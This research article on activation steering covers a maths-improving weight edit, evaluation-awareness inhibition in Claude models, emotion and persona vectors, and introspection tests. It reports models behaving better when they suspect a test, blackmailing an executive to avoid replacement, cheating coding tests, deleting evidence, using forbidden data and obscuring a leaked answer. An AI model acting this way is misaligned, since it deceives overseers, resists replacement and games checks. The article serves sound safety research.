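
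A steering vector that works at one layer may not work at an earlier one. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) stopped Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small reasoning model, from repeating itself by making an edit that amounts to adding a fixed vector in each of its first three layers. This raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, from 15% to about 45%. Adding all three vectors in the first layer instead raised it only to 21%.

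Attention heads at later positions can read a changed state, so a vector added at one early token can influence the whole answer. Adding the vector at every token applies the same change at each position. The best place to add it depends on where the model uses the information, which is why Zahedi and colleagues' "Texas" edits worked at the "Dallas" token but rarely at the last one.

The distance the state moves depends on both $\alpha$ and the length of $v$. *Selective Steering* scales each vector to length 1, so $\alpha$ is the distance moved. With an unscaled difference of means, a strength of 1 moves the average negative state onto the average positive one, as the last row of the first table in the worked example shows. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* used strengths of up to 0.5 for a difference of means but up to 4 for a vector from a different criterion, in the same network. The effect also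 depends on the length of the state, which tends to grow with depth as more components add to it, so the same $\alpha v$ is smaller relative to a later state.

Too much strength ruins the text, and the toy model shows one reason. As $\alpha$ grows, the steering vector makes up more of the final state. The logit difference levels off at 2.24 whatever the prompt, and every other logit also approaches a fixed value. A heavily steered model therefore gives nearly the same next-token probabilities in every context, so a real model would repeat the same few words. If the researcher adds a huge vector at every position, all the states also become nearly identical after normalisation, and attention heads can no longer pick out particular earlier tokens.

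The output starts to degrade well before that extreme, because later layers receive states unlike any that occurred in training. Rimsky and colleagues found that large strengths lowered the quality of open-ended answers, as judged by GPT-4 and people. Researchers usually try a range of strengths, measure the wanted behaviour and the quality of the text at each, and choose one that improves the behaviour without lowering the quality much.

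### GPT-6 Astra's edit to Qwen

A fixed $\alpha$ steers with the same strength whether or not steering is needed. In November 2026, researchers found that a much-discussed edit to a model's weights was a form of steering with variable strength.

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at maths without gradient training. The small model often falls into thinking loops, repeating the same few lines until it runs out of tokens. Astra changed 0.016% of the small model's weights, and accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Takehi and colleagues presented this as evidence that language models can natively read and write the weights of other networks.

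*Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) describes how Astra computed a loop direction $v$ as a difference of means. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a looping version of it. It averaged the residual states over the productive texts and over the looping texts, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the result to length 1.

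Astra then edited the final matrix of the MLPs in layers 15 and 19. Each column $w_j$ of that matrix is one neuron's fixed output vector. The edit subtracted a multiple of the column's component along $v$:

$$w_j \to w_j - 6\,(v \cdot w_j)\,v$$

A multiple of 1 would have removed the component, but a multiple of 6 reverses its sign and makes it five times as large. Suppose a column has a component of 0.2 along $v$ and its neuron has an activation of 3. Before the edit, the neuron added $0.6v$ to the stream, a push towards looping. After the edit, it adds $-3v$, a change of $-3.6v$. If the neuron's activation is 0, the edit adds nothing.

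Summed over all the edited columns, the effect on the residual stream is

$$h' = h + (s \cdot m)\,v$$

where $m$ holds the MLP's neuron activations and $s$ has one fixed number per neuron, equal to $-6\,(v \cdot w_j)$ for edited columns and 0 for the rest. This is the steering formula with $\alpha$ replaced by $s \cdot m$. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, made the point explicitly, calling the edit a special case of context-dependent activation steering. Since the equivalence is plain algebra, it leaves no room for dispute about what the edit does.

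How much credit Astra deserves for reading weights remains open to argument. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, points out that Astra worked in Python and could run the model on up to 50 batches of text, as a human engineer would. When Astra did read raw numbers without tools, the networks were far smaller. Finding the direction took 15 minutes by Barry's account, and choosing the columns and the multiple took about 8 hours of trial and error.

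In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) objects that Takehi and colleagues did not compare the edit with ordinary removal of a direction. Astra's trials, which Barry tabulates, come close to that comparison. The trials used small batches of practice problems, so the figures are rough.

| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| Random direction | 12.5% |
| Every column, multiple of 1 | 33% |
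| Every column, multiple of 3 | 48% |
| 64 columns per layer, multiple of 6 | 55% |

A multiple of 1, which stops these two MLPs from writing along the loop direction, accounted for about half of the gain. The rest came from pushing in the opposite direction. Other components can still write along the loop direction, so this isn't quite the full removal Maier had in mind.

Seeing the edit as steering made it easy to improve or simplify. Barry recorded the neuron activations on looping and productive tokens, then used linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to choose an $s$ that steers looping tokens strongly and productive ones hardly at all. With Astra's direction, this edit changed an eighth as many weights as Astra's and scored 51.7% on MATH-500, against 50.9% for Astra's in the same tests. Wang, Hsu and colleagues trained $s$ instead, and also did better than the original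 edit.

They also report that Astra's short invented texts gave a substantially better direction than Qwen's own output did. Barry's results also favor invented texts but suggest a smaller gap. His direction from the model's own looping text reached 47.8%, about 4 points lower than the one from invented texts, and did slightly better on a test of instruction following.

The edit's strength varies with context. Syed measured how much the 64 neurons in each layer write along the loop direction and found that they write 40–56% more on looping text than on reasoning that finished. So the edit is still about two-thirds as strong even when the reasoning finishes.

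Syed's edit to the same model shows that ordinary training can also produce a steering vector. Gradient training on a small number of weights mostly changed four channels in the first three layers whose activations are nearly constant. Changing what such a channel writes adds nearly the same vector at every token. Syed then trained only those four channels, calculated the three vectors that should be equivalent to the edit, and added them to the original model. On 96 problems, the steered model scored 45.8%, the edited model 42.7%, and the original 11.5%. The vectors did not reproduce all of the edit's effects, since the edited model finished its reasoning on 69 problems and the steered model on 57.

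Which edit scored higher depended on the token limit for the model's thinking. At 4,096 tokens, a 1,398-weight version of Syed's edit, mostly in those four channels, scored 39.5% and Astra's edit scored 6.7%. At 32,768 tokens, Syed's scored 45.7% and Astra's 52.1%. This is a poor test of constant against variable strength, because the two edits also use different layers, nearly perpendicular directions and different estimators.

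Syed then added a larger gradient edit of 139,750 weights on top of Astra's. At full strength the combination scored 49.7%, less than Astra's edit alone, because the model stopped thinking too soon. The combination scored 62.2% at half strength and 59.8% at quarter strength.

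## Experiments that steer a model to test what it represents

Astra's edit to Qwen was a success because it raised maths scores, regardless of what the loop direction represented. Researchers also use steering to test hypotheses about what a model represents. They make a vector for a concept, strengthen or weaken it while the model runs, and check whether the model's behaviour changes as the hypothesis predicts. This is most useful when the model's own words are poor evidence, for example when researchers suspect that a model behaves well only because it recognises a safety test.

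### Does Claude behave well because it recognises tests?

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. The model rarely misbehaved in safety tests, but it often remarked that the situation looked like a test. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, couldn't rule out that this evaluation awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an experiment that weakened the model's representation of being in a test. The researchers steered in the negative direction of several vectors, a method they call inhibition. Some of the vectors were sparse autoencoder features, including one labeled "Fake or suspicious content". Four others each came from a single pair of prompts. For one of these, the researchers took the activations at the last token of "The following is a fictional scenario." and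 subtracted those for "The following is a real scenario." They chose the steering strengths by hand to get large effects without garbling the text, and left garbled responses out of the analysis.

The main test used 100 honeypots, which are invented scenarios that give the model a tempting chance to do something wrong.

| Condition | Mentions being in a test | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, no steering | over 80% | 0% |
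| Sonnet 4.5, evaluation vectors inhibited | less often with every vector | mostly 0–5%, at most 8–9% |
| Sonnet 4.5, steered with ten random features | smaller reductions | 0% |
| Sonnet 4, no steering | — | about 11% |

The random features show that a disturbance of this size doesn't generally produce misconduct. They are a looser control for the vectors from prompt pairs, because Anthropic gave all the features the same length but let the lengths of the prompt-pair vectors vary. One or two misaligned responses out of 100 are weak evidence on their own, but eight or nine are hard to attribute to chance when the random features produced none.

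In one honeypot, the model has been sharing a company's techniques with students and can delete the evidence during a maintenance window. It normally refuses without mentioning tests, but it deleted the files when steering inhibited the vector for "testing versus conversation". This suggests that evaluation awareness can affect the model's behaviour even when the model doesn't mention it. But the steered model wrote no reasoning about whether to delete the files, which is unusual for misconduct in these scenarios. Anthropic acknowledges that the steering may simply have made the model reason less well.

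The effect varied a lot between scenarios. On 50 prompts that tempted the model to sabotage research, inhibition raised the rate of misaligned actions from zero to a few percent, or one to a few responses. In scenarios about financial crime, the rate stayed at zero. A snapshot from partway through training was more sensitive, and with some vectors it behaved worse than Sonnet 4 on the honeypots. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness probably explains some, but not all, of the improvement in the model's behaviour over training.

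Anthropic also had another model hold longer conversations with Sonnet 4.5 to draw out bad behaviour. Inhibiting the "Fake or suspicious content" feature increased several kinds of concerning behaviour more than inhibiting random features did. In one case, Sonnet 4.5 used private data marked "DO NOT USE" to train a content filter, while writing that this violated the company's policy. Most of the increase came from the model going along with harmful instructions, and it did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own.

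This pattern would also make sense if the vector represents suspicion in general, because a less suspicious model would be easier to lead astray whether or not it recognised a test. Anthropic similarly considered whether the vectors mix evaluation awareness with a tendency to behave ethically. It thought this unlikely because the prompt pairs never refer to good or bad behaviour. That reasoning doesn't rule out suspicion, which is in the feature's label. A researcher could check by inhibiting the same feature while the model handles realistic scam emails. If the model fell for more scams, the feature would represent more than tests.

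The features are also somewhat related to behaviour without steering. Anthropic sampled ten responses to each honeypot from the earlier snapshot and looked at those that did not mention testing. The features' activations were a weak but better-than-chance predictor of which of these responses were misaligned. So evaluation awareness probably affects ordinary responses, though most of the variation has other causes.

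It is also unclear how much awareness the steering removed. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites the experiment as a success for very simple methods and says that Anthropic seemed to get Sonnet "to not think it was in an evaluation". But the researchers counted how often the model mentioned a test. A vector could make the model mention tests less often without much reducing its ability to recognize them, and the experiment would then understate how much awareness matters.

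Researchers can get around this by training a model to act differently under evaluation, so that they know in advance what it would do if it didn't suspect a test. Hua describes this approach in *Tim Hua's Shortform*. In "Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed" (2025), he and his colleagues trained a model to add type hints (optional notes in Python code) only during evaluations. A steering vector derived from the model before this training made the trained model write code as it would for real users, even when the prompt clearly signaled an evaluation. This is good evidence that such a vector can remove the effect of evaluation awareness in at least one case, although a behavior that researchers trained in deliberately may be easier to remove than one that arose by itself.

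### Later audits of evaluation awareness

Anthropic has repeated the inhibition test on later models. For Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected organisations in April 2026, Anthropic used three vectors for recognising a test, sensitivity to monitoring, and behaving differently when observed. The control vectors came from pairs of sentences such as "The train arrived at the station." and "The train left the station." These are better controls than random features because Anthropic made them the same way as the vectors under test.

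Inhibiting the three vectors moderately increased misaligned behaviour in an early version of the model. As with Sonnet 4.5, compliance changed most, so general suspicion remains a possible explanation. The model cooperated more with users who wanted to misuse it, but effects on deception were small, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. The steered model still behaved better than unsteered Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

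Anthropic also measured the same model's awareness separately with an activation verbaliser. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) explains how to train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. In the audit of Mythos Preview, 7.6% of the model's turns showed evaluation awareness, mostly without the model mentioning it, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In about 2,700 turns from Anthropic's own coding work, the figure was 0.3%. Anthropic also made a probe from contrasting prompts, much like the steering vectors, but its results agreed only weakly with the verbaliser's. The two methods may be measuring somewhat different things, and it isn't obvious which one inhibition suppresses.

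Awareness of being evaluated has since become more common. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions evaluations significantly more often than earlier models, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. In Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic again found significant rates of this awareness, which the model didn't always put into words.

### Emotion concepts and blackmail

*Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), from Anthropic's interpretability team, uses steering to test whether emotion concepts affect what Claude does. The team had Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, then ran the stories back through the model and extracted a characteristic vector for each emotion. The vectors respond to more than emotional vocabulary. As the Tylenol dose a user reported taking increased, the "afraid" vector became more active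 and the "calm" vector became less active, although only a number in the prompt had changed.

In the blackmail test, the model plays an email assistant that learns that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 chose blackmail 22% of the time. Adding the "desperate" vector raised this rate to 72%, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. The vectors had similar effects on cheating in coding tasks whose tests could be passed only by cheating.

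Comparing emotions helps to rule out the possibility that steering merely disrupts the model. A vector that only confused the model might reduce blackmail, which takes some planning, but would be unlikely to triple it. The effects also differed by emotion. A moderate amount of "anger" increased blackmail, while a large amount made the model reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Weakening "nervous" also increased blackmail. These results fit the emotions' names, though several other patterns could probably have been given a reasonable explanation too.

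Anthropic calls these representations "functional emotions" and says that the results don't show whether Claude feels anything. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that even this term is only partly justified, because human emotions reorganise attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, whereas Claude's representations change its output without doing so. It also describes Claude's consistent vector for each emotion as odd, since human emotions have variable neural signatures. Both objections concern the term, and a vector could still affect whether Claude resorts to blackmail even if the term is wrong.

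*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) raises a more serious objection to the experiment itself. Characters in stories tend to be desperate when they have few options left. A vector made from stories about desperation may therefore partly represent having few options, and steering may work through that part, which would make the emotion only a proxy for the situation.

Peiris's best evidence comes from the Mythos Preview audit. In tests of destructive actions, such as an agent taking a drastic step nobody asked for, vectors for positive emotions increased the behaviour and vectors for negative emotions reduced it. The "paranoia" and "perfectionist" vectors both made the model deliberate more, although perfectionism is a character trait and not an emotion. Peiris suggests that both vectors move the model into a careful, risk-aware context. That would explain their similar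 effects, and why negative emotions seem protective here while desperation seems dangerous in the coding tasks.

Some of Peiris's other evidence is weaker. When Mythos Preview tried to prove something unprovable, "desperate" rose during its honest attempts and fell when it settled on a trivial version of the problem. "Hopeful" and "satisfied" then rose as it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris considers the satisfaction anomalous because the model had achieved nothing. But a person who believed a bad proof would also be satisfied, so both explanations predict satisfaction.

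Peiris also argues that if desperation caused the cheating, more of it should make the model sound desperate. In Anthropic's experiments, the steered model sometimes cheated in calm, methodical prose, while weakening "calm" produced outbursts in capital letters. But people can be desperate without showing it, so the calm tone is only weak evidence that desperation didn't cause the cheating. At one point, Peiris says desperation steering changed the model's tone but not its behaviour, the reverse of what Anthropic reported.

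To decide between the explanations, she proposes applying the emotion vectors to cases for which Anthropic has so far reported results only from other tools. In one of these, Mythos Preview accidentally saw the answer to a task and widened its confidence interval so that the result would look "tight but not implausibly tight". Features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were active. If activation along the emotion vectors stayed flat in such cases, a monitor for desperation would miss deliberate concealment.

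That would show that emotion vectors miss something important, but it wouldn't establish what raised the blackmail rate. To test that, researchers would need to steer with vectors for situations while holding emotion constant. They could make such a vector by contrasting stories about calm people who have run out of options with stories about calm people who have plenty. If it increased blackmail as much as "desperate" did, Peiris's account would be much more plausible.

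### Persona vectors during training

The emotion vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant at the moment, including a story character's. In "Persona Vectors", Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for longer-lasting traits and asked whether vectors could detect and control changes in a model's character during fine-tuning. They focused on evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and a tendency to make up facts, in two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

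The persona vector method takes only a trait's name and a short description as input. A language model writes pairs of system prompts, one encouraging the trait and the other discouraging it, along with questions likely to bring it out. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of prompt, and another language model scores the answers for the trait. The persona vector is the difference between the model's mean activations for answers that show the trait and for those that don't. In the basic steering test, adding the vector makes the model express the trait.

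Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on many datasets and measured how far each one's activations moved along each persona vector. Movement along a trait's vector correlated at 0.76–0.97 with the change in how strongly the model showed that trait. As a control, they compared movement along one trait's vector with changes in a different trait. These correlations were lower, at 0.34–0.86, though some were still high.

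Some of what the vectors track is probably common to several traits. Some datasets shifted more than one trait, and training on mistaken answers to maths problems could make a model more evil as well as less accurate. A general direction for "bad assistant" would explain much of this. The higher correlations for matching traits suggest that each vector also contains something specific to its trait, but they don't show how much.

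Steering during training gives a more direct test. Subtracting a persona vector after fine-tuning reduces the trait but can also lower the model's general performance. Chen and colleagues found that it often worked better to add the unwanted vector during training and remove it afterwards. For example, suppose sycophantic training data would push a model's state from 1 to 3 along the sycophancy direction. If the researcher adds 2 units of the vector during training, the state is already at 3, so fitting the data requires little change to the weights in that direction. Removing the vector then returns the state to about 1.

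This worked for all three traits and damaged general performance less than steering after fine-tuning did. The result is fairly good evidence that fine-tuning changes behaviour partly by shifting activations along these directions, because supplying the shift from outside made much of the learned change unnecessary. But the method would work equally well with a vector that combined several bad traits, so it is still uncertain exactly what each vector represents.

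### Asking a model whether someone has steered it

The experiments described so far measure whether steering changes a model's behavior. In October 2025, Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, instead asked whether a model can notice the steering. Asking a model about its internal states reveals little on its own, because the model can give a plausible answer without access to them. If researchers inject a known concept first, they can check the model's answer against it.

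To make a vector for "bread", the researcher records the model's activations just before it answers "Tell me about bread" and subtracts the average for 100 other words. The researcher then tells the model that it may contain an injected thought, adds the vector, and asks whether it detects one and what the thought is about. Space Daily's *Researchers slipped a single word, 'bread', directly into an AI model's own neural activations* (2026) reports that Claude Opus detected the injection about one time in five and never claimed to detect one in 100 trials without an injection.

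Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, also tested whether models keep track of their intentions. If a researcher puts an out-of-place word into a model's answer and then asks about it, the model usually disowns the word. Injecting the same concept into the model's activations from before the word makes it more likely to accept the word as intended. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best. Lindsey concludes that models have some functional awareness of their own states, but stresses that this awareness is "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

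The 100 clean trials show that the injection caused the reports, but not that the model examined its own state, because steering could produce the same answers more directly. Suppose the logit for "no" is normally 2 above the logit for "yes", and a strong injection disturbs the model enough to raise "yes" by 3 relative to "no". The model then outputs "yes" when asked whether it detects a thought. When it has to name the thought, the injected vector for "bread" raises the logit for "bread". The resulting report is correct, but both parts are ordinary effects of steering.

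To test whether injecting a concept simply makes a model more likely to say yes, researchers can inject it and ask an unrelated question whose answer is plainly no. If the model starts saying yes to that too, its reports of injected thoughts are weak evidence of introspection. Lindsey ran this control on Claude and found no significant increase in wrong "yes" answers. *Introspection or entropy?* ran a similar test on open models, comparing how much injection shifted answers towards "yes" on the introspection question and on factual questions unrelated to the concept. It concluded that current open models don't meet the conditions needed to distinguish introspection from reports that only vary with the model's state.

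*Latent Introspection* (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The experimenters injected a concept early in the conversation and later asked the model about it. The injection shifted answers to control questions less than answers to the introspection question. The model's answers also carried up to 1.66 bits of information about which of nine concepts had been injected, about half of the $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits needed to identify the concept perfectly. A general push towards "yes" couldn't convey which concept was injected, but a push towards words related to that concept could.

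The model detected 0.3% of injections with an ordinary prompt, but 39.9% with a prompt that explained how introspection might work in a language model. Even when the model answered that it had noticed nothing, the logit lens showed signs of detection at intermediate layers, which faded towards the final layers.

Companies train models to play an assistant, and the assistant may deny having inner states because such denials are part of its character. A model that says it doesn't detect an injected concept may therefore be playing this role rather than lacking the information. A "yes" is also less convincing when the prompt describes introspecting models, because the prompt may encourage the model to play one. The evidence is more convincing if the prompt increases correct detections much more than false ones and the model names the right concept.

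The researcher's choice of comparison words also affects the result. Subtracting the average vector for 100 miscellaneous words from the vector for "bread" leaves much of what foods have in common. Subtracting the average for 100 other foods would remove most of that. If a model reported "bread" when steered with the first vector but nothing when steered with the second, its apparent introspection would depend partly on how the researcher defined the concept. Repeating the experiment with several sets of comparison words would show how large this effect is.

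In December 2026, Derek Shiller reviewed a year of such work and reran the existing experiments on a wide range of models. In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) calls the results "fairly messy". He finds that explanations without introspection can account for much of the apparent success and generally undermine the case for introspection. His conclusion assumes that one shouldn't take for granted that current training is likely to produce introspection. Someone who did expect introspection could read the same mixed results less harshly.

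Even so, Shiller's conclusion seems right for the open models, where researchers can run the controls and the simpler explanations fit the results well. It is less certain for the Claude models that Lindsey tested, because outsiders can't steer them. Shiller accepts that he can't test the strongest candidates for introspection, and argues that the companies with access to them now have to show that their models are different.

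## What a steering effect shows about the concept behind the vector

The experiments on test awareness, emotions, character traits and injected thoughts all go from a change in behaviour to a claim about what the model represents. Written out, the argument runs:

1. Adding the vector $v$ raises behaviour B.
2. A researcher built $v$ from examples that differ in concept C.
3. The model treats $v$ as it treats its own states about C.
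4. Therefore the model represents C along $v$, and uses that representation when it does B without steering.

In the blackmail experiment, B is blackmail and C is desperation. The second half of the conclusion wouldn't follow even if all three premises were true. A hose can make a lawn wet, but that doesn't show a hose is why it was wet this morning. Evidence about ordinary behaviour has to come from runs without steering. The premises also have problems.

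### Whether the vector changes the behaviour or only the answer

Researchers often measure B with multiple-choice questions, so the effect may depend on the format. Gao, Peng and colleagues tested this in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) using NormBank, a dataset of social situations in which a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected. They built difference-of-means vectors from prompts with the options A = taboo, B = normal and C = expected, for four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Then they kept each vector fixed and reassigned the letters. If A now stands for "expected", a vector for the concept "expected" should favour A, while a vector for the letter C should still favour C.

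The table gives the average shift in log-likelihood towards the target answer and away from its rival, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length.

| Meaning of A, B, C in the test | Shift by original letter | Shift by original meaning |
|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (unchanged) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
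| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

The vectors' effect depended more on the letter than on the meaning under every relabelling, and under two of them the vectors pushed the models away from the intended meaning. A researcher who used only the original letters would have seen a large effect and attributed it to social norms.

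The likely cause is where Gao and colleagues read the activations. At the last token before the answer, the options are already in the context and the model is about to output a letter, so the examples for "expected" also have the upcoming answer C in common. When they read the activations at the end of the scenario instead, before the options appear, the letter effect fell by 98%. They also split each vector into a part along the directions that most affect the letters' logits and a remainder. The first part had 15.4% of the squared length but kept 96.3% of the letter effect. Removing that part didn't make the vectors follow the meaning any better, so these weren't good concept vectors with some letter information mixed in.

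Other vectors passed the test. On Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of moral judgements about actions, the steering effect depended more on an option's meaning than on its letter under all five relabellings. The same was true on NormBank for one of the four models, Qwen, in a larger version of the test that varied the symbols and the order of the options.

Testing a vector on free-form answers avoids the problem with answer letters, but the results can differ from those of multiple-choice tests. Gao and colleagues tried Rimsky and colleagues' published vectors on two Llama 2 models. The refusal vector raised the multiple-choice score a lot without making the models refuse more in their written answers. The sycophancy vector made the written answers more sycophantic without raising the multiple-choice score.

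A vector's effect can also depend on which answer the model already prefers. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a vector for Gemma-3-4B that was meant to favour correct answers but favoured whichever answer, correct or wrong, the model already gave more probability. A vector that doubled every logit difference would do the same, turning a lead of 0.5 for either answer into a lead of 1. On questions the model usually gets right, this would look like a vector for truth.

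Even a robust steering effect may change a different behaviour from the one that matters. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) applied the same vectors at the same strength while models answered questionnaires about risk and while they performed risk-taking tasks. They compared nine ways of making the vectors in four open models, and found that the directions that change what a model says about its risk-taking are largely separate from those that change what it does. A vector that makes a model describe itself as reckless is therefore weak evidence about why the model takes risks.

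### Many vectors with the same effect

The second premise is nearly always true, because the researcher chose the examples. But a steering effect can't establish the stronger conclusion people tend to draw, that $v$ is the only direction for C, because many other vectors would have the same effect.

Suppose a researcher steers the toy model after its last layer, where the Mary-minus-John direction is $(2, -1, 0)$. Adding $(1, 0, 0)$ raises the unscaled logit difference by 2, and so does adding $(1, 0, 5)$, because the third coordinate has a weight of zero. But $(1, 0, 5)$ points almost entirely along that third coordinate, so a researcher who took it for the concept's direction would be mostly wrong. Adding $(-1, -4, 0)$ also raises the difference by 2, even though it points partly away from $(1, 0, 0)$.

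After the final normalisation, the two vectors' effects are no longer exactly equal. From the earlier state $(0.5, 2, 0)$, the first vector gives a scaled difference of 0.5 and the second gives 0.22, because the second makes the state much longer. The vectors also affect other words differently. The third coordinate raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally, so $(1, 0, 5)$ makes both names more likely relative to words whose logits don't depend on that coordinate. A very large set of vectors is equivalent under a single behaviour score, and measuring more of the output narrows it down.

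Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, try to prove the point for the whole output. For small strengths,

$$\text{logits}(h + \alpha v) \approx \text{logits}(h) + \alpha J v$$

where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the state. If $J v_0 = 0$ for some vector $v_0$, then $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect to first order, and so does $v$ plus any multiple of $v_0$.

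The algebra is sound, but it applies only if such a $v_0$ exists. A vocabulary has far more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so the null space of $J$ (the set of vectors it sends to zero) may contain only the zero vector. $J$ also changes from prompt to prompt, and $v_0$ would have to be in the null space for all of them. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate the size of the null space from how activations vary over 200 prompts, and acknowledge that they haven't verified that this matches the null space of $J$. With one state per prompt, 200 prompts can show variation in at most 199 of the 4,096 dimensions in their Llama model.

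Their experiments support a looser claim. They made vectors for five traits, such as formality and politeness, in two open models. Adding a random perpendicular vector of length 1 hardly changed the trait scores, which is unsurprising because a random direction among thousands rarely has much to do with a given trait. More interestingly, they made two vectors for each trait, one from a difference of means and one from PCA. The cosine similarity of the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the trait scores under them never differed by more than 0.27 standard deviations. For sentiment in Llama, the vectors were about 123 degrees apart and the scores differed by only 0.19 standard deviations.

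The outputs weren't identical, though. When Venkatesh and Kurapath added a perpendicular vector as long as $v$ to $v$ itself, the logits moved 54% to 105% as far as they had when $v was first added. They stress that this is less than the distance between the logits under $v$ and under an unrelated random vector of the same length. But that comparison is uneven, because two perpendicular vectors of equal length are $\sqrt{2}$ times as far apart as $v$ is from $v$ plus the perturbation. If all directions mattered equally, the ratio of the two logit distances would be about 0.71. In Qwen, the ratios were 0.67–0.73. In Llama they were 0.47–0.68, which is some evidence that perpendicular directions matter less there. So the experiments show that a trait score doesn't determine a single direction, but they don't show that different vectors are interchangeable inside the model.

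Comparing vectors with sparse autoencoder features gives a similar result. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested steering vectors for 950 concepts in a small Gemma model, checking whether the autoencoder feature for the same concept ranked among the top 20 in each vector's decomposition. It did in at most 0.4% of cases, with four steering methods at five layers. The autoencoder could be part of the reason, since it may split a concept among many features or have none for it. Still, the result counts against assuming that the difference-of-means vector and the feature with the same label estimate the same direction.

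### Steered states that no prompt produces

The third premise connects the experiment to the model's normal operation, and one way for it to fail is for steering to produce states that never occur normally. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that this almost always happens, in a strict sense. Let $\tilde{r}$ be a steered state on one prompt and $r'$ an ordinary state at the same layer on another. For a difference-of-means vector made from at least two examples on each side,

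$$P(\tilde{r} = r') = 0$$

The probability is over the random initial weights. The proof assumes that those weights come from a continuous distribution, that training takes a finite number of gradient steps, and that the MLP's activation function is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. GELU, which GPT-2 uses, is real-analytic. Under these assumptions, the squared distance between the two states is a real-analytic function of the weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of probability zero. The proof then gives an example of weights for which the distance isn't zero, which rules out the first case. Even if someone designs a vector to match another prompt's state exactly at one position, the states at the next position almost surely differ.

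This is a weaker objection than it sounds. There are only countably many prompts, so their states are scattered points in a continuous space, and almost any change to a state gives one that no prompt can produce. Even adding a billionth of $v$ would do this, but nobody would expect the later layers to process the result abnormally. The important question is how close steered states come to ordinary ones, and Mishra and colleagues leave near-matches to future work. The theorem also doesn't cover quantised models, which store numbers coarsely enough that exact matches might occur.

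Their experiments give more evidence about the distance between steered and ordinary states. They steered three models of about a billion parameters or fewer, either away from refusing harmful requests or towards an "evil" persona. An algorithm called SipIt then tried every token in the vocabulary at each position to find one that gave the observed state. It recovered the original prompts from ordinary states, but found no match for the steered states even at the first token. In most cases, the tokens whose states were nearest spelled out the original prompt, and running the model on them gave the unsteered answer.

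SipIt is limited to prompts of the same length, so Mishra and colleagues also put up to 64 examples of harmful answers before the request. With 32 or more examples, a small Llama model began to comply, as it did under steering. But the examples moved its states further from the steered ones, which suggests that prompting and steering produced compliance in different ways.

Total distance between states is a crude measure of whether a long prompt and a steering vector work in the same way, because the prompt changes much besides the model's tendency to refuse. Suppose steering moves a state from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 0)$, and a long prompt moves it to $(1, 5)$. The prompted state is 5 away from the steered state, while the original state is only 1 away, even though the prompted and steered states have the same first coordinate. If only that coordinate controls refusal, the prompt and the vector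 affect refusal in the same way.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) gives a more worrying reason to doubt that steering imitates ordinary states. It studied vectors for four simple word tasks in two models, and the vectors that worked were much larger than the changes that occur naturally. The experimenters also added each vector at its usual layer and subtracted it later. If the vector had switched the model into doing the task, some of the effect should have survived the subtraction. But when they subtracted the vector soon after adding it, the task-specific effect disappeared entirely. The effect survived only when they subtracted the vector so late that comparison vectors had also begun to change the answer.

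### One direction, several behaviours

Hewitt's single direction produces four behaviours at four strengths. This is a problem for the third premise even if every steered state is close to an ordinary one, because if the direction stood for one concept, more of it should mean more of that concept. In a second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steer for their own task, but whose sum steers for an unrelated third task. The first result conflicts with the part of the linear representation hypothesis that says scaling a vector changes the intensity of its concept, and the second conflicts with the other part, which says adding vectors combines their concepts.

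A single layer with thresholds is enough to produce both effects. Let $a$ and $b$ be how far the state extends along two vectors, and suppose that the next layer computes scores for three tasks, replacing any negative score with zero:

$$\text{task 1: } a - b \qquad \text{task 2: } b - a \qquad \text{task 3: } a + b - 1$$

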